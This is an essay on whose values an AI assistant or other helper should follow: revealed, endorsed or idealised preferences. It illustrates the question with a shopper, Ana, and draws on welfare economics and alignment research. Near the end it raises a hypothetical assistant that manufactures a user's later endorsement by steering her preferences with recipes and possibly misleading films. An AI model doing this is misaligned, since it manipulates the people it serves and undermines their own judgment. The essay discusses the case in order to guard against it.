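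A card lists what to attend to but not how much each item matters. Ana's card might include whether a hen can move about freely and whether refusing the Sunday roast will hurt her grandmother, but she would still have to decide what to do when these conflict. Some values may not fit on a card. Rafael cares about football but thinks it worthless, so he would probably deny that following it is part of living well. Leaving football out might be sensible when deciding how an AI should behave, but it makes the card an incomplete description of Rafael.

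Values cards are one example of what Edelman and colleagues call "thick models of value", which include some account of what a value is and how it relates to others. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about. They describe four ways to add this structure:

- Restrict the form or subject of values, as the cards do.
- Require a link to real life, so that a rule counts as a norm only if, for example, a community accepts it.
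- Require that a value be useful from many points of view, as honesty is.
- Accept a new value if it improves on an old one. For example, respect for a listener might explain when honesty matters more than tact.

A model that records improvements can show why someone changed her mind. If Ana replaced "eat less meat" with "avoid farms where hens can't move", the model could record that her old rule ignored how the animals lived. But each way of adding structure excludes some things that people care about, and someone has to decide that those aren't values. Edelman and colleagues accept that they take a stance on what values are, though not on which values people should hold. They also call the approach "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

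Detailed descriptions of the same person can also disagree. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared two charts of each participant's values, one based on a standard psychological survey and the other drawn by a language model from the participant's casual conversations. The charts agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean that they ranked everything in the same order. When participants compared their charts without knowing which was which, 75 per cent thought the survey chart represented them better, and 25 per cent preferred the model's. The model did better where survey questions were ambiguous, and worse on values that had never come up in conversation. The participants' verdicts are useful evidence, but they are also self-descriptions, so they aren't an independent check on either chart.

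A better description can still help Ana notice what she has left out. If her card lists only a hen's freedom to move, it gives her no reason to refuse chicken grown from cells. She may find she doesn't want to eat that either. She would then have to work out whether the card is missing something she cares about or she is just put off by unfamiliar food.

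## Which values should count when the three conflict?

Ana can take her time deciding about chicken grown from cells, but a friend who does her shopping this week has to choose what to buy. Her habits, her conclusion about meat and what she would want if she understood hens better may each suggest a different choice. A government deciding whether to tax sugar and a company whose software recommends videos face the same problem on a larger scale.

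### Choices that aren't mistakes

Economists have traditionally judged a policy by whether it gives people more of what they would choose. This works badly when choices depend on details that don't seem to matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a free mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could take either a mug or money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong.

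In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose respecting the consistent part of a person's choices and accepting that the rest is ambiguous. They separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the time or which option is the default. A person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If Ana never picks liver when she could have lentils, her friend can rank lentils above liver. But if she orders lentils on Sunday for Thursday's dinner, then picks chicken in the shop on Thursday, the rule doesn't rank lentils against chicken.

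The rule can't give an advisor circular rankings. Suppose Ana unambiguously chose lentils over liver, liver over tripe, and tripe over lentils. If all three were on the menu, lentils would rule out liver, liver would rule out tripe, and tripe would rule out lentils. But she has to pick something, so at least one of the three rankings must be false. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any rule that ranks more options will sometimes overrule a choice.

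This caution can leave an economist with few options she can rank, because the more situations she considers, the more conflicts she is likely to find. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let her exclude choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they look left, although the cars come from the right. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice like this a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses when he understands his options. The visitor is wrong only about what will happen if he steps out, so someone who pulls him back isn't replacing his values with her own.

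They would use evidence other than choices to identify misunderstandings. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should follow the choice he made after hearing both descriptions. They argue similarly that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward when users see things they associate with the drug, so economists should rely on choices that users make when those things are absent. This argument is more controversial, because people who regard addiction as a strong appetite would reject its normative assumption that the brain is malfunctioning.

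Ana doesn't seem to misunderstand anything when she buys chicken. Her Sunday order could be the better guide because she isn't facing temptation, or her choice in the shop could be better because only then does she fully appreciate what she would be giving up. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices can't settle this. In their view, asking her which choice to respect doesn't help either, because an answer on Sunday is another choice she makes away from the chicken. One can reply, as to Watson's similar objection to higher-order desires, that Ana's conclusion already takes her appetite into account.

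### Is there a rational agent inside Ana?

Other economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they hadn't made errors. Critics and some defenders of this approach call it preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", want to steer people towards better choices without removing any options. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at the front of the counter and cake at the back. Thaler and Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they regard a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

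Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a more mathematical version for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but his answers conflict. The doctor would use the answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and how much extra weight he gives to losses, then calculate what he would have chosen without these biases. However, the extra weight on losses may reflect what the patient cares about rather than a bias.

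Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained what mental process would produce such preferences. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available piece of information. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If these facts don't determine how he should weigh pleasure against health, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. Joe might not be making an error either, and he may have no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

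They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Some households pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated, and it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. But tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

This objection is strong against anyone who expects purification always to find an answer, but it has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who rank two options only when the choices they keep agree. Thoma (2020) argues that their framework survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink the moral basis for measuring welfare without paternalism.

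Defenders of purification also deny that they need to assume an inner agent. Suppose a woman wants to stay healthy, knows that her sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one. We can say that she would be more consistent if she skipped them, without claiming that a consistent woman is hidden inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) maintain their objection in *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to Hausman. The defenders seem right about this woman, since describing a more consistent version of someone isn't a theory of how her mind works. But she could also become consistent by caring less about her health. A defender would have to explain why that is a bigger change than giving up the binges, and in Joe's case preferring cake and preferring fruit may be equally small changes.

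Sugden would rather judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people than by estimates of their welfare. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers his criticisms and argues that his alternative also has limitations. Extra opportunities do little for a visitor who looks the wrong way before crossing the road, and they don't help Ana's friend decide what to buy.

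### The case for each layer

Edelman (2021) wants designers to stop relying on revealed preferences, but he acknowledges their advantages. Choices leave a record that others can check. They reflect things about a person's life that an expert might not know, and they force her to set priorities. She often makes them in private, where she has less reason to show off. A government that follows people's choices also has few excuses to interfere with them.

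The main danger of following revealed values is that a helper may strengthen a habit or a constraint and call it respect. Someone may buy a car only because there is no bus. In another of Edelman's examples, a group of friends would all like to move to a different city, but only if the others come too. They all stay, so their behaviour suggests that each prefers to stay. If Ana's friend copies her usual basket every week, he makes it a little harder for her to do what she has decided.

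Following endorsed values would leave the decision to Ana's own judgment. She can explain her conclusion, correct a friend who misunderstands it, and withdraw it. If she asks him on Sunday not to bring her chicken, then gets hungry on Thursday and asks for some, he has a good reason to refuse. She foresaw this situation when she made the request. He no longer has that reason if she tells him after a calm weekend that she has changed her mind.

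But a sincere, considered judgment can be wrong. Ron endorses taking the wrong medicine, and Huck at first endorses turning Jim in. People who want a particular answer can also choose when to ask. In a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch.

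Even the phrase "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous. It could refer to what a person judges now or to what she would judge if she made no errors. Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between these interpretations. A policy may make her better off by the second standard but not by the first.

Idealised values have the advantage of allowing for errors like Ron's, but a helper can also use them to justify paternalism in the name of a better self. Ana can show what she bought with a receipt and say what she endorses, but she has no comparable way to contradict a claim about what she would want if she were wiser. If she protests, the helper can say that only her present, ignorant self objects. And since different ways of reflecting may lead to different values, he could pick a way that supports what he already wanted to do. A government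 could similarly ban meat on the grounds that fully informed citizens would want the ban.

Yudkowsky's rules for CEV are meant to limit this danger by requiring more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. A simpler safeguard is to give people the missing information and let them decide. If Ron's doctor explains why the other medicine is better and he then asks for it, she can give it to him because he now endorses it. The words "look right" on London's roads help visitors without forbidding them to cross. Idealised values are therefore a much better reason to inform people than to overrule them. Overruling someone is easiest to defend when the error is factual, the harm is serious and there is no time to explain, as when someone steps in front of a bus.

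Some people can't use the information. Bernheim and Rangel accept that paternalism may be necessary for young children and people with dementia, since all or most of their choices may rest on misunderstanding. They suggest looking at what similar people choose when they reason soundly. For a person with dementia, a friend who knew her well before her illness might be a better guide, because he would also know which values she used to endorse.

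A government has more reason than a friend to correct only clear factual errors and to leave people a way to refuse its help. A friend can ask Ana what she wants and find out the next day that he was wrong, but a government usually can't ask each citizen, and its mistakes affect millions of people who differ from one another.

### What should a machine follow?

A program that shops for Ana could follow any of the targets that Gabriel distinguished in 2020. If it followed her instructions literally, it would respond to "get the usual" by buying chicken, even when she had guests who don't eat it. If it followed her intentions, it would allow for the guests. It could also follow her revealed preferences, her interests, or the preferences she would have if she were informed, and these could lead to three different baskets. Gabriel also discusses values, in the sense of what is morally right,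 which might lead the program to consider the chicken's welfare. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

In practice, most researchers use preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They collected papers that cited four influential works, largely about training models on human feedback, so their sample probably overstates how common this is across the field.

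Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. People form preferences from reasons and values, which they can't always measure on a single scale, and a consistent set of preferences may still be unacceptable. Thick models of value are meant to record some of what a ranking leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. This explains why Ana's friend may tease her about the chicken while a supermarket's program probably shouldn't. But the negotiators would still have to decide whether a good shopping assistant follows her habits or her resolutions.

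Social media companies have followed revealed preferences by ranking posts according to what people click, like and share. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied the feeds of about 800 American Twitter users in 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Of the political posts that Twitter's algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in a feed of the latest posts. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to those in the feed of the latest posts.

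When the researchers ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feeds became less angry and hostile, but they warn that this kind of ranking might reinforce echo chambers. The study is good evidence that engagement can be a poor guide to what people say they want. It is weaker evidence about endorsed values, because users were giving quick opinions of individual posts, and someone who thought for longer might want to see more posts she disagrees with.

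A machine could instead try to infer the value behind a person's choices. The *Deep Value Benchmark* gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and who all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant could learn that she values explanations, or only that she picks family doctors. The benchmark tested nine language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on similar choices by imaginary users. In the examples, a value always appeared with a superficial feature, so a user might consistently prefer options that avoided harm and used formal language. The models then had to predict which option the user would pick when the two were separated.

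The models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50 per cent. Seeing 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. In a follow-up, instructions to follow the value raised the rate to just 33 per cent, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

The value and the feature always went together in the examples, so either could explain the user's choices, and following the feature wasn't strictly an error. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the models had then been told which kind of explanation to look for. The researchers checked that people could match the options to the values, but told them which values were involved, so we don't know how well people would do at the models' task. Even if a model found the right value, that value would only be the best explanation of the user's choices,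 and she might not endorse it.

Inferring values from choices becomes even harder if the machine also affects what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that a machine should improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within certain limits. One limit requires later endorsement. When the person looks back at the end of some period, using the preferences she has by then, her dissatisfaction must not exceed a set level. If an assistant suggests lentil recipes to Ana for a year and she is glad of it afterwards, it meets this requirement.

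But the assistant could produce the endorsement it needs. If it spent the year showing her recipes for fried chicken and cheerful films about farms, she might be just as glad in December. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. The assistant must not be expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out the films if they were misleading. It also must not move her preferences too far from some baseline, such as what they would have been if the assistant had intervened minimally. This second limit might rule out the recipes even if they contained nothing false.

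Suppose we could score Ana's liking for chicken from 0 to 100. Each week, we measure how far the assistant has moved her score from the baseline, and we allow a total of 100 points for the year. Keeping her score 10 points from the baseline for ten weeks would use up the allowance, as would keeping it two points away for fifty weeks. This limits slow manipulation, but it counts a change in the same way whether Ana was manipulated or learned something true and important about hens. Kanwal and Tran leave the allowance, the baseline and the method of measurement open, and they accept that someone has to decide which changes in a person are improvements.

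They also discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which permits only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so a machine that followed it might often do nothing.

Another safeguard would be to ask Ana at the start of the year as well as at the end. If she asked the assistant in January to help her eat less meat, and in December she is glad that it did, the assistant is much less likely to have produced her approval. But this test would also exclude some good influences, because people can't ask in advance for a change of mind they don't expect.
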